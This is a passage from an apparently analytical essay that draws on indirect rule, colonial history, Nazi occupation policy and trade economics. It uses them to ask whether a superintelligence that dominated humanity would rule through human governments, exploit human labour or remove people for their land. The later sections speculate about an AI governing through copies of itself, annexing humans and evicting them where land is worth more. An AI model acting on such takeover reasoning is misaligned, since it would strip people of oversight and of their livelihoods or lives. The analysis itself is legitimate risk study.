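Indirect rule is the dominant state's best choice when war costs 5 but not when it costs 3, and indirect rule and war are equally good at a cost of about 4. Even below that point, the local leader may see war coming and avert it by making concessions. With a war cost of 3, a leader who moves policy to about 0.63 gives the dominant state as much as it could expect from fighting. Lake calls this coercion. The dominant state gets its concessions without paying for anyone's support.

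The dominant state could also keep the allied group but replace its leader. If the new leader had a competence of 0.95, policy would move to 0.665 and the dominant state would get 6.35, minus the cost of the replacement. It would therefore replace the old leader if that cost were less than about 1. In this model, a leader is much less secure than the arrangement of ruling through the allied group.

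Lake concludes that indirect rule becomes more likely as governance costs fall. This holds if "governance costs" means the cost of a given change in policy. In the example, if moving policy from 0.32 to 0.56 cost 3 instead of 0.3, indirect rule would be worth only 2.6, and the dominant state would do better to leave the country alone. But the conclusion doesn't follow directly from the formula, because γ is both what the dominant state spends and what moves policy. Each extra unit of support in the example costs 1 and brings in 8, so spending more makes indirect rule worth more.

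Indirect rule moves policy further from what the opposition wants. Benjamin Fordham, who reviewed the book, points out that this is likely to make people hostile to the dominant state. He adds that an ally can be expensive to keep in power and may draw its patron into unwanted conflicts.

### The Caribbean, Europe and the Middle East

Lake compares three regions where the United States has ruled indirectly. He described his ratings for the Middle East as tentative.

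| | Caribbean Basin, 1898–1932 | Europe, 1945–1955 | Middle East, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the ally's wishes are to American ones | Moderate | High | Low |
| Ally's power at home | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high |
| Leader's competence | Low to moderate | High | Moderate |
| American chance of victory in a war | High | Moderate | High |
| Cost of war | Low | High | Moderate |
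| Governance costs | Low | Moderate | High |
| Cost of replacing the leader | Low | High | Moderate |

For the Caribbean, the model predicts indirect rule with frequent changes of leader, and coercion where leaders are incompetent enough. In *Hierarchy in the Caribbean and Central America* (2024), a chapter of the book, Lake argues that local elites were powerful but could not impose their policies on the rest of society without American help. The public resisted, mostly through anti-Americanism. In Europe, the allied groups were strong and wanted much the same things as Washington, so the United States might have got acceptable policies without supporting them. In the Middle East, the model predicts indirect rule unless it becomes too expensive, in which case the United States would coerce governments or leave them alone.

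Fordham thinks the theory explains several puzzles, including why the United States has promoted democracy so half-heartedly and why people in allied countries often resent it. He doubts that indirect rule was the only process at work. Lake also chose the ratings himself, knowing what had happened. The comparison therefore shows that the theory can describe these regions, but it is only a weak test of the theory.

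The Caribbean is the most useful of the three cases for judging how a dominant power treats the very weak, because the United States could fight there so easily. American troops occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934 and the Dominican Republic from 1916 to 1924. They killed people who resisted, but both countries survived as states and their populations stayed. The United States did keep Puerto Rico, which it took from Spain in 1898. The ease of war in the region therefore made intervention common, but the United States did not usually annex the places where it intervened.

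### The problem of hidden effort

In Lake's account, an ally that accepts support does what it agreed to do, but a real ally may take the money and neglect the work. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose effort it cannot see. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) analyses a ruler who depends on a local authority to prevent raids, riots or tax evasion. The local authority is better at this than the ruler, but the work takes effort. When a large disturbance happens, the ruler can't tell whether the local authority was negligent or unlucky.

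A simplified example shows why this leads to violence. Suppose a chief can prevent most raids, but the effort makes him worse off by 2 units a year. A serious raid happens in 10 percent of years if he tries and in 40 percent if he doesn't. If the ruler punishes him after every serious raid, not trying raises his chance of punishment by 30 percentage points. For the effort to be worthwhile, the punishment must therefore make him worse off by at least 2/0.3, or about 6.7 units. A chief who always tries will still be punished about one year in ten. The ruler may know that the chief was probably unlucky, but if the ruler forgave him, the chief would have no reason to try.

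Padró i Miquel and Yared conclude that repeated interventions are part of the ruler's best policy, even though they burden the ruler, and are not a sign that indirect rule has failed. Because of that burden, the ruler is willing to intervene only if cooperation will resume afterwards, so interventions are temporary. Very harsh punishments have to be short for the same reason. When force takes fewer resources, the ruler's interventions in this model become harsher but not more frequent. This counts against the expectation that a more powerful ruler will be gentler because controlling people has become easier.

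Padró i Miquel and Yared find that how a ruler controls a local authority depends on the cost of replacing it with another that is just as good. If that cost is above a threshold, the ruler punishes the local authority by force; otherwise it only ever threatens to appoint someone else.

Rome used both methods. Between about 20 BC and AD 60 it had fewer than thirty legions, or roughly 350,000 soldiers including auxiliaries. That was too few to defend all its frontiers, so it relied on client kings and tribes from Mauretania in north Africa to Armenia. Herod kept order in Judea without any Roman troops, though the area later needed as many as three legions. In the east, where dynasties were well organised, Rome usually rewarded or demoted individual rulers. Across the Rhine, where chiefs had less control over their people, it punished whole tribes. In AD 9 Arminius, a noble of the Cherusci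 with Roman citizenship, destroyed three legions. The Romans fought a brutal campaign in response from AD 14 to 16, then returned to managing the tribes through diplomacy and later made Arminius's nephew king. Most of the client kingdoms eventually became provinces, including Judea, Mauretania, Thrace and the Nabataean kingdom in what is now Jordan. Indirect rule had postponed annexation, sometimes for several generations, and the inhabitants generally stayed in place after it.

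### Where a working state already exists

*An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (Gerring and colleagues, 2011) argues that the more centralised a weaker society already is, the more likely a dominant power is to rule it indirectly, through local institutions. A conquering power can give orders to a king who already has tax collectors and judges, but where it finds only scattered villages, it has to build an administration first and may as well staff it with its own people.

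Whether a conqueror rules through local intermediaries depends partly on who the conqueror is. A study of colonial Africa, summarised by Poliscidata, found that the British tended to do so where a centralised state already existed, but the French did not. An empire's administrative habits and ideology also affected the choice. If two empires treated similar kingdoms differently, either cost was not the whole explanation or they assessed it differently.

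The finding offers humans limited reassurance, because the theory explains only how a stronger power rules a place once it has decided to govern it. Humans have governments nearly everywhere, so a superintelligence that wanted something from people could rule through existing ministries, courts and police. But the theory gives no reason to think a centralised society is more likely to survive if the stronger power wants its land.

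### The princely states of British India

British India is the longest well-documented example of a power choosing between direct and indirect rule. In 1910 the British recognised about 680 princely states, ranging from a few villages to Hyderabad, which covered 98,000 square miles. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer 2010) reports that these states had about 45 percent of the area and 23 percent of the population of British-controlled India, excluding Burma and Sind. These figures imply that the states were a little over a third as densely populated as the districts Britain governed directly.

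The British controlled India's princely states through officials called Residents. *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* (2008) describes how a single Resident could steer a state by giving its prince "advice", which spared Britain the expense and political difficulties of annexing it. After 1818, when Britain became the dominant power in India, the princes could not declare war, deal with other states or employ Europeans without permission. Many had to limit their armies. In the states Iyer studied, tribute ranged from nothing to 28 percent of revenue. Most princes ran their own courts and collected their own taxes.

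Britain also kept annexing Indian states for a century. Iyer studied 415 modern districts and records when and how Britain acquired the territory of 269 of them.

| Period | Districts annexed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1757–1818 | 192 | 3.1 |
| 1819–1847 | 42 | 1.4 |
| 1848–1856 | 34 | 3.8 |
| 1857–1947 | 1 | 0.01 |

The East India Company, which governed British territory until 1858, acquired most of these districts by war. In the early decades it officially wanted to avoid taking too much territory, because it was weak and preferred a buffer between itself and the stronger Indian empires. It still annexed 192 districts in that period, so its declared preference for indirect rule did not guarantee that any particular ruler would keep his territory.

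Annexation sped up under Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856. Earlier governors had usually let a ruler without a natural son adopt an heir. Between 1835 and 1847, fifteen rulers died without natural heirs, and the British annexed only one of their states for that reason. Dalhousie announced that such states would normally pass to the Company. In eight of the states in Iyer's study, the ruler died without a natural heir while Dalhousie was in office, and he recommended annexing all eight. Four, including Jhansi and Nagpur, came under lasting British rule. He also annexed Oudh, a large state in the north, on the grounds that its king governed badly.

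In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. Oudh became one of its main centres, and the dispossessed queen of Jhansi joined it. Many of the remaining princes sent troops to help the British or protected Europeans in their territory. The Crown took over from the Company in 1858, and Queen Victoria's proclamation promised, "We desire no extension of our present territorial possessions." Britain mostly kept that promise. The only later addition in Iyer's count came from an exchange of territory with the ruler of Gwalior.

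British policy changed soon after the revolt showed how dangerous annexation could be and how helpful the princes were, which is strong evidence that such risks and benefits matter. It does not show that Britain would have been as restrained had another revolt been impossible. By 1858 Britain had also taken much of the best land. The districts it annexed averaged 1,503 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 1,079 in the princely states, and they had less barren ground.

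The princes' own positions remained insecure. Between 1858 and 1947 the British deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 states that Iyer studied, usually replacing him with a brother, son or cousin. An Indian dynasty generally had another candidate available, so this fits the prediction that a dominant power will prefer replacing a ruler to fighting a punitive war when replacement is easy.

### Were people better off under the princes?

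Iyer asked whether the two kinds of rule had different effects on ordinary people decades later. From 1956 to 1987, districts that Britain had governed directly had more irrigation, used more fertiliser and produced higher yields. But the British had chosen land that was good for farming, so these differences could be due to rain and soil rather than government.

Under Dalhousie's policy, Britain was much more likely to annex a state if its ruler died without a natural heir between 1848 and 1856. Such deaths probably had little to do with how good the land was, so Iyer got around the problem by comparing places according to whether one had occurred, leaving out those that Britain had annexed earlier. By this method, direct rule brought no significant advantage in farming. The directly ruled districts had fewer schools, health centres and roads after independence, and more poverty and infant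 mortality.

Some of the gaps were large. In a simpler comparison that adjusted for geography, the share of villages with a road was about 11 percentage points lower in districts annexed because the ruler died without an heir than in the former princely states, and the share with a middle school was about 8.5 points lower. Iyer also looked at deaths without an heir in a period when they did not lead to annexation and found no such effect, which makes it less likely that the deaths themselves caused the gaps. Still, the method depends heavily on a few annexations, since the four states that Britain kept under this policy account for only sixteen modern districts.

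Iyer suggests that the princes had better incentives than British officials. Princes expected to rule for life, while in 1936 two-thirds of British district officers had been in their posts for less than a year. A prince could lose his throne for governing badly, whereas an incompetent official was usually moved to another district. The former states whose rulers Britain had deposed did no better than the directly ruled areas, which is consistent with her view that the quality of the ruler mattered. The princely states also collected more tax per person, so lighter taxation cannot explain their advantage.

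The people, then, may have been better off under their own ruler with British supervision than under British officials. But this compares two kinds of domination and, as Iyer notes, cannot show how India would have developed without colonial rule. It also doesn't measure how much money indirect rule saved the British.

### The end of the princes

The princely states that Britain never annexed disappeared within three years of its departure. British supremacy over them, known as paramountcy, lapsed at independence, when British India was partitioned (Svensson, 2016). The princes signed treaties joining India or Pakistan, sometimes under threat of force. By 1950 India had brought all the states within its borders under the same administration as the rest of the country. It paid the former rulers an annual income until 1971.

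Hyderabad held out for a year before Indian troops took it in September 1948. A committee appointed by the Indian government later estimated that at least 27,000 people died in the violence during and after the takeover, most of them Muslims. In most other states the change was peaceful and people stayed where they were.

The new Indian government had several advantages over the British. It already had a trained civil service across most of the country, its officials were Indian, and it could claim to represent the people whom the princes ruled. The princes did little that it could not do itself, and they stood in the way of the kind of country it wanted. Ruling through the princes had depended on Britain's needs, and a stronger state with different needs ended it almost at once.

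### Venezuela in 2026

The United States faced a similar choice in Venezuela. After American forces seized Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would "run" the country. According to Phenomenal World's *Bolivarian Twilight* (2026), he was already in talks with cooperative officials in Caracas. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and the interior and defence ministers kept their posts, although American prosecutors had charged both with drug offences.

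*From Regime Change to Regime Management*, written at the Washington think tank CSIS days after the raid, explained why the administration had left so much of the old government in place. Removing all of it would have required a ground invasion and a long military presence, and Panama, a much smaller country, had taken nearly 26,000 troops in 1989. The opposition, led by María Corina Machado, was more sympathetic to Washington but had no control over the army. Under what the analysis called "regime management", the United States would tolerate Rodríguez's government if it acted against organised crime, reopened the oil industry to American companies and distanced itself from China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

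American control became extensive. Cortellessa reported in *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy* that Rodríguez was in almost daily contact with Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and consulted him about appointments, including her choice of defence minister. James Story, a former American ambassador to Venezuela, told Cortellessa, "They are doing everything that we ask them to do."

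The United States also controls Venezuela's oil money. Buyers of Venezuelan oil pay into an account managed by the US Treasury, and Venezuelan officials need American approval to spend it. By the end of September the account had taken in $12.26 billion, mostly from oil, and almost 99 percent had gone back to Venezuela, according to an accounting firm's report described in *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (Lee and Goodman 2026). In Lake's model the dominant state pays its ally, but here most of the payment is the weaker country's own income, so the support costs the United States very little.

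The case otherwise fits Lake's account only partly. Rodríguez, a committed socialist and the daughter of a Marxist guerrilla, did not lead a group that already shared Washington's goals. Machado's side came closer to sharing them. In the earlier numerical example, an allied group with a force of only 0.1 instead of 0.4 would need twice as much support to produce the same policy. Washington preferred a less friendly government that could make the army obey, and relied on the threat of another attack to keep it cooperative. Lake would probably call this coercion, at least at first, though it increasingly looks like indirect rule as regular supervision and money supplement the threats.

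The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Venezuela* argues that the United States is moving beyond hegemony to more direct control. That fairly describes control of the oil revenue, but Venezuelans still run the ministries, the police and the army. The arrangement is somewhere between a client state and indirect rule, and it comes close to empire by Doyle's test of effective control.

Indirect rule may also make it harder for the people of a weaker country to change their government. In June the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry* warned that American control of the money, without public accounting or a clear plan for democracy, might entrench a corrupt regime. The administration has since pressed both sides. In October it told Rodríguez not to interfere with Machado's political activities, according to press reports relayed in Montero's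 *EEUU exige a Delcy Rodríguez no interferir en la agenda política*. In late November the State Department welcomed a fourth round of talks between Venezuelans and called for credible elections, but the elections still had no date, according to Mann's *US Wants Credible Vote From Venezuela Talks* (2026). In early December White House officials warned Machado not to disturb American oil deals. A Pentagon office owns 35 percent of the largest venture, according to The Rio Times' *US Warns Venezuela Opposition on Oil Deals* (2026). Washington evidently wants its interests to survive a change of government, whichever group it rules through.

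### If loyal administrators cost almost nothing

Human rulers have long been short of loyal, competent administrators. Officials need food and pay, take years to train and often don't speak the local language. They may also steal from the treasury or rebel. An AI that governed through the like-minded copies Bostrom describes might have none of these problems. It could put a capable official in every village for little more than the cost of computing.

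Something like this has happened before on a much smaller scale. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that better transport and communications encourage rulers to centralise by making direct rule cheaper. It uses two cases, the Oyo Empire in west Africa and Mysore in southern India, as a first check on the theory. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* finds a similar pattern among armed groups in eastern Congo. At first a group typically leaves taxation and justice to the village chief, especially if he is powerful. The chief helps make the group legitimate, and over time it collects more of the taxes itself and takes over his role as judge. The study suggests that rulers govern indirectly only temporarily, while they lack information or legitimacy, and stop when they become able to replace the local elite.

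Lake's formula for war leaves out the cost of governing a country after conquering it, which copying would reduce. Suppose that in the earlier example war costs 3 and governing the country directly after a victory costs another 4. Because the dominant state wins nine times out of ten, its expected payoff falls from 6.32 to 2.72, well below the 5.3 it gets from indirect rule. If governing costs only 0.1, the payoff is 6.23, and conquest remains the better choice until the governing cost reaches about 1.1. A ruler might therefore get rid of a useful client simply because its own administration had improved, even if the client was as obedient as ever.

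For a singleton, war would also cost almost nothing and victory would be almost certain, so in this example it would get 10 from direct rule and 5.3 from indirect rule. Low costs would also remove much of the protection that small states have had because they were worth little. If the stakes were 1 instead of 10, the dominant state in the original example would leave the country alone if conquest and administration together cost 0.7, but would take over if they cost 0.1.

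A superintelligence might still have some reasons to keep human governments, but they would probably be weaker than they are for human rulers. Local officials know things about their communities that are hard for outsiders to learn, but the Congolese armed groups learned what they needed from the chiefs they later replaced, and a superintelligence would presumably learn faster. People are also often more willing to obey authorities they recognise. That reduces a ruler's need for force, so it matters less to a ruler that can use force easily. Willing obedience would matter more if the AI were trying to rule without harming or frightening anyone, but then the AI would already care about people for some other reason.

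A more durable reason to rule through humans might be that the AI's copies are not completely loyal. Their goals might diverge as they learned different things or worked on different problems, and a capable administrator with its own goals could seriously threaten the original. Several Roman generals used their legions to seize the throne from emperors. An AI worried about its own copies might prefer human officials, who would be less competent but could not overthrow it. This is speculative, and the AI would probably keep only as many governments as it found useful. The argument also would not apply to a true singleton, which by definition has no need to fear its administrators.

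People would not necessarily die if they lost their governments. In the eighteenth century the Qing dynasty replaced many hereditary chiefs in south-west China with appointed officials. The change provoked uprisings, which the Qing suppressed with great violence, but most of the population stayed and paid taxes to the new officials. The Qing had found a cheaper or more reliable way to govern these people, and still wanted them as subjects. Thompson's taxing AI could do the same, using copies of itself to collect what it had previously collected through human ministries. The AI would then have annexed humans instead of ruling them indirectly, and their survival would depend on whether it still wanted what they produced.

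## Does the dominant power need what the weak produce?

What conquerors wanted from a place has often made a great difference to whether its people survived. The Qing kept most of the people of south-west China alive because farmers paid taxes. British settlers in Australia wanted land for sheep and had little use for the people already living on it.

### Labour or land

*Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) distinguishes colonies that lived off native labour from colonies whose founders came to stay and wanted the land. Rulers of the first kind needed the natives alive and working, but settlers who wanted the land saw the natives as an obstacle to taking it and followed what the historian Patrick Wolfe called a "logic of elimination". He distinguished this from genocide, because settlers could also get rid of a people by expelling them, taking away their children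 or absorbing them into settler society.

Java under Dutch rule is a case of the first kind. From about 1830, the colonial government made villages grow coffee, sugar, indigo and other crops for export, and paid them well below market prices. At its height, this policy, known as the Cultivation System, involved over 70 percent of Javanese households. In the 1850s it supplied more than half of the Dutch government's revenue, according to *The Demographic Effects of Colonialism* (de Zwart, Gallardo-Albarrán and Rijpma, 2022). Profits between 1831 and 1870 came to about 930 million guilders, based on figures in Touwen's *The Economic History of Indonesia*.

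The population still grew. De Zwart and colleagues list crop payments in total and per person, which imply that the districts covered had about 5.8 million people in the 1830s and 13.7 million in the 1870s. Officials missed many people in the early counts, so the true growth was slower. When the Dutch later decided that Java had too many people, they responded with irrigation, schools and settlement on other islands, as New Mandala describes.

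The colony of Victoria, in south-east Australia, is a case of the second kind. *Fractional Identities* (Smith, McCalman and colleagues, 2008) gives the following figures. The first is an estimate, and the second is a rough estimate.

| Year | Aboriginal people in Victoria | Sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1788 | 60,000 | 0 |
| 1835, when permanent British settlement began | 15,000 | few |
| 1853 | 1,907 | 6.5 million |
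| 1901 | 652 | 11 million |

The sheep took over the water and pasture. Settlers shut Aboriginal people out of their hunting and foraging lands and killed some of them. Tuberculosis, syphilis and other diseases killed many more, and few Aboriginal children were born. By 1901 the colony had 1.2 million white inhabitants.

The last figure exaggerates the deaths. An act of 1886 declared that people of mixed descent were not Aboriginal, and officials gradually stopped counting them. Almost 30,000 Victorians identified themselves as Aboriginal in 2001, far more than births among the officially counted population could explain. But the half of the survivors who lived outside the government's reserves in the 1860s seem to have left few identifiable descendants.

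### Disease, and labour colonies that killed

Disease weakens the comparison between Java and Victoria. The estimate that Victoria originally had 60,000 Aboriginal people assumes that smallpox epidemics around 1788 and 1829 each killed half the population. If so, 45,000 of the roughly 58,000 people lost by 1853 had died before permanent settlement began, and demand for land or labour doesn't explain those deaths. The Javanese had traded with the rest of Asia for centuries and had already been exposed to most of the same diseases. But smallpox can't explain the whole decline, because Victoria's remaining Aboriginal population fell by 87 percent between 1835 and 1853.

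Disease also affected what colonists wanted. Wolfe observes in *The Settler Complex* (2013) that new colonists generally tried to make the natives work for them but soon gave up, because natives could escape to friends nearby and died in large numbers from imported diseases. Settlers then brought in slaves, convicts or indentured workers and called the natives lazy. In some places, settlers may have wanted only the land because the people who could have worked it were already dying.

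Many settlers did live off native labour. Developing Economics' *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (2020) objects that Wolfe's followers have concentrated on Australia, the United States and Canada, and neglected Algeria, South Africa and Mexico, where settler regimes grew mainly by exploiting native people. These cases limit the scope of Wolfe's theory, but they fit the idea that being useful helps people survive.

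Labour colonies that killed on a huge scale are harder to reconcile with that idea. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned from 1885 to 1908, managers used terror to make people work, and hundreds of thousands or even millions died. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, points to this case and the genocide of the Herero and Nama in German South West Africa from 1904 to 1908. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had argued against destroying the Herero, partly because the Germans needed them as labourers and herders. After the Herero rebelled, General Lothar von Trotha had them driven into the desert anyway. Fear and the desire for revenge can outweigh the value of labour, and fear may also have done so when the Qing destroyed the Dzungars.

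Even in Java, usefulness gave individuals limited protection. Dutch officials and Javanese chiefs received a percentage of the crop, so they gained from higher output but lost little when a worker died. Malnourished men caught infections on crowded plantations and carried them home. De Zwart and colleagues compared sixteen districts from year to year and found higher mortality where the government demanded more workers. To test whether the demand for labour caused the deaths, they used changes in world coffee and sugar prices, which affected that demand but were otherwise unrelated to local health, and got a similar result. In 1840 each additional thousand workers meant about 30 more deaths, according to VoxEU's *Demographic effects of colonialism*. The government was then forcing 1.1 million people to work, about 11 percent of the island's population, according to Wageningen University's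 *Forced labour in nineteenth century Java cost many lives*. If the estimate held for all of them, the system was killing some 33,000 people a year.

Scarritt argues in *Extractive Labor* that colonial rule kills the workers it depends on because racism marks some of them as disposable. Another reason is that owners can often replace workers easily. When a worker dies, the owner loses only the price of a substitute, however much that worker produced. Planters in Jamaica bought well over half a million captives from Africa, yet only about 310,000 people were enslaved there when Britain abolished slavery in 1834. In the United States, which banned the import of slaves in 1808, the enslaved population kept growing.

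The American South is also a better test of Wolfe's distinction than Java and Victoria, because the same white settlers dealt with two peoples at once and regarded both as inferior. Wolfe cites Ronald Takaki's figures for the cotton frontier, where the United States uprooted about 70,000 Cherokee, Creeks, Choctaws, Chickasaws and Seminoles, and slave owners moved hundreds of thousands of black people onto the land to work it. The settlers expelled the people whose land they wanted and kept those whose labour they wanted. Racism made both crimes easier, but it does not explain this difference in treatment.

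### Germany in France and in the east

Nazi Germany treated occupied western Europe very differently from the occupied east. In the west it mostly wanted what existing factories and farms produced. The armistice of June 1940 left a French government in place at Vichy, and Germany charged it 400 million francs a day for the occupation, which a German negotiator told the French would be enough "to buy the whole of France". The charge was far more than the occupation cost.

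*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts France's payments to Germany at 19.5 percent of French national income in 1940, about 37 percent in both 1941 and 1942, and 55.5 percent in 1943. These shares are somewhat too high because the income figures miss much of the black market. Germany obtained about 17 percent as much revenue from France as it raised from its own taxpayers, and it let the French decide how to find the money. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, fewer than 40,000 German occupation officers, many of them unfit or over age, administered the whole country.

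After some initial looting, Germany's leaders intended to strip France of most of its industry and turn it back into a farming country. They changed course when the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in the winter of 1941–42 and they needed French factories for a long war.

Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) uses this occupation and several others to argue that a ruthless invader can profit from an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996) calls his answer firm but heavily qualified. The gains were large but not decisive. HGW Davie's *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy* (2019) puts them at 10 to 15 percent of the German economy in any one year of the war. The occupation impoverished France, but most of the population survived.

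Germany wanted food and land in the east. In May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion of the Soviet Union, officials planned to feed the army and the German public on grain from Ukraine and southern Russia, cutting off the cities and northern regions that normally ate it. The minutes of one meeting recorded that many millions of people would undoubtedly starve. Economic guidelines three weeks later described tens of millions as superfluous and said they would have to die or move to Siberia. A separate SS scheme, the General Plan for the East, proposed removing about 31 million people from Poland and the western Soviet Union over some thirty years and settling Germans in their place.

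Germany never controlled the east firmly enough to starve whole regions as planned. But it besieged Leningrad, where at least 800,000 civilians died, and it let around two million Soviet prisoners of war die by February 1942, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. By then it was short of workers, so it began to use the surviving prisoners as labour and brought more than two million Soviet civilians to Germany, many of them by force. Germany treated them brutally, but it had planned to let such people starve and was now feeding them, however badly, because it wanted their work.

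The difference between Germany's treatment of west and east is hard to attribute to economics alone, because racial ideology also played a part. The Nazis classed Slavs as subhuman and had wanted to colonise their land long before they calculated any grain balance. They looked down on the French too, but had no such plans for most of France. The Nazis may therefore have spared the French because they needed French factories or because they hated the French less.

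Two other groups help to separate these explanations. The Czechs were Slavs, and Nazi planners meant to expel or Germanise them after the war. But Czech factories made tanks and guns, so during the war Germany kept the Czechs at work and fed the arms workers fairly well. That suggests usefulness mattered even for a people the regime despised. The murder of the Jews suggests the opposite. In late 1941 the German commissioner for the Baltic region asked Berlin whether he should kill Jewish workers whom the army's workshops needed. The ministry replied that economic considerations should play no part. Germany also deported about 75,000 Jews from France while it was extracting so much from the rest of the population, and very few came back. Usefulness could delay or soften the treatment of some victims, but it did not save people whose killing the regime had made an end in itself.

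### Comparative advantage

Economists have a more general reason to think that the strong gain from keeping the weak around. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both profit from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each can specialize in the goods where it has a comparative advantage, meaning those it can make while giving up less of other goods than its partner would.

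Suppose a strong country can make 20 tools or 10 sacks of grain in a day, and a weak one can make 1 tool or 2 sacks. The strong country is twenty times better at making tools and five times better at growing grain. But it gives up 2 tools for each sack it grows, while the weak country gives up only half a tool. Both therefore gain if the strong country buys grain from the weak one at any price between half a tool and 2 tools per sack.

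Each country has ten days. Without trade, each spends five days on tools and five on grain. With trade, the weak country grows only grain and sells 8 sacks for 8 tools, while the strong country spends 5.7 days on tools and 4.3 on grain.

| | Tools | Sacks of grain |
|---|---|---|
| Strong country alone | 100 | 50 |
| Strong country with trade | 106 | 51 |
| Weak country alone | 5 | 10 |
| Weak country with trade | 8 | 12 |

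Both countries end up with more of both goods. The strong one gains the equivalent of 8 tools, or about 4 percent of its working time, by trading with a neighbour that is worse at making either.

The theorem compares trading with not trading and assumes that each side keeps its property, so it leaves out the possibility that the strong country takes the weak one's fields. The strong country could grow 100 sacks in ten days on the same land where the weak one grows 20. In this example, it gains from leaving the work to others because it has no spare days. A country that could easily copy its workers would run short of land long before labour.

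The weaker side must also produce more than its upkeep. A country that fed itself before trade began can still do so afterwards if it keeps its land. If it has to rent the land, it must outbid anyone who could use it better. A country that could grow only 20 sacks of grain on land that rents for 50 could not pay the rent, and its people would starve even though its comparative advantage in grain had not changed.

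Something like this happened to horses, an example Yudkowsky uses in his essay on sunlight. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but they needed feed from land they didn't own, and farmers could use that land more profitably.

### A hectare with and without its people

Suppose a hectare yields 5 units a year with its present occupants, who need 3 to live, and 50 without them, after all running costs. A much stronger party has four choices.

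| What the stronger party does | Its yearly income | Occupants' yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 0 | 5 |
| Taxes everything above subsistence | 2 | 3 |
| Buys them out for 5 a year | 45 | 5 |
| Evicts them and pays nothing | 50 | 0 |

Taxing them is a poor choice here, because Thompson's condition requires people to be worth more to the ruler than their resources, and the people on this hectare are not. Even if eviction cost 100, the stronger party would recover that in just over two years.

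Buying the occupants out would leave nobody worse off, as long as they could find food and somewhere to live with the money. But the stronger party keeps 5 a year more if it evicts them. At the patience of 0.9 used earlier, paying 5 a year forever is equivalent to paying 50 today, so the stronger party would pay only if eviction cost more than 50. At a patience of 0.99 the equivalent is 500, so a more patient party is willing to spend more on force. Even if it agreed to pay, it could stop once the occupants had left. A party that cared only about income and could evict people almost for free would evict them.

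Real land can have a gap like this. The world has roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area would supply about 70 kilowatts on average, assuming 180 watts of sunlight per square metre and 20% efficiency. That would run around fifty high-end AI chips with their cooling, while the person fed from the same land uses about 100 watts. An AI could narrow the gap by making food more efficiently than crops do, since feeding people would then take far less land.

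### Would human labour keep its value?

The optimistic argument assumes that computing power is limited. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI did every job better. Each hour of computing spent on one task is unavailable for another, so it makes sense to leave some tasks to humans. Thompson expects a superintelligence to leave zinc mining to people for the same reason.

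Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) works out what human labour would be worth once computers can do all economically valuable work. Some tasks might still go to humans, but wages would approach the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose an hour on a chip can replace a day of someone's work, and that hour would earn $3 elsewhere. Nobody would pay the person more than $3 for the day. If better software cuts the time to a tenth of an hour, the limit falls to $0.30, unless computing time has become more valuable. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of total income falls towards zero as computing power grows, although wages need not fall.

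Smith and Restrepo therefore agree that human work could keep some value, though the high wages Smith describes require computing power to remain scarce enough. But people can live off their work only if it earns enough to cover their upkeep. Matthew Barnett argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that wages could fall below that point if the number of AI workers grew much faster than land and other resources. Each additional worker would then add less, and human wages would fall along with the value of the AIs' work.

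People who lose their wages might live on what they own. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) predicts that nearly all income will go to the owners of capital once machines can fully replace workers, and proposes taxing it to limit inequality. The tax would need a government able to collect it. A singleton could ignore human property rights and tax laws, so income from shares or land would be no safer than wages.

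Some work might keep its value because people prefer a human to do it, as many would with a priest, a nurse or a footballer. But those customers are also human, and they need an income to pay for it. A superintelligence might itself want something only humans can supply, such as evidence about how an evolved species thinks. It could probably get that from a small number of people, or from records, so this would be a weak reason to keep eight billion people.

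## Does the dominant power fear what the weak may become?

A stronger power can kill a people out of fear even when they are useful to it, as happened to the Herero. But fear does not fully explain the killing, because war destroys things that both sides want, and even a frightened ruler could often do better by making a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fail to make one.

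### Dividing 100 without a war

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, the stronger side has a 0.8 probability of winning, and the war costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to the stronger side and 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to the weaker one. The stronger side prefers any share above 70 to fighting, and the weaker side would rather concede any share below 90 than fight. Both therefore prefer any division between those limits to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width, 20, is the combined cost of war to both sides.

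Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that even a side that is certain to lose has some bargaining power. If the stronger side were sure to win a prize worth 100 but would lose 10 in the fighting, war would be worth 90 to it, so the weaker side might still keep up to 10. If the stronger side would lose only 1, the weaker side could hope to keep at most 1. The weaker side's own losses don't help it, since they only make it more willing to give in.

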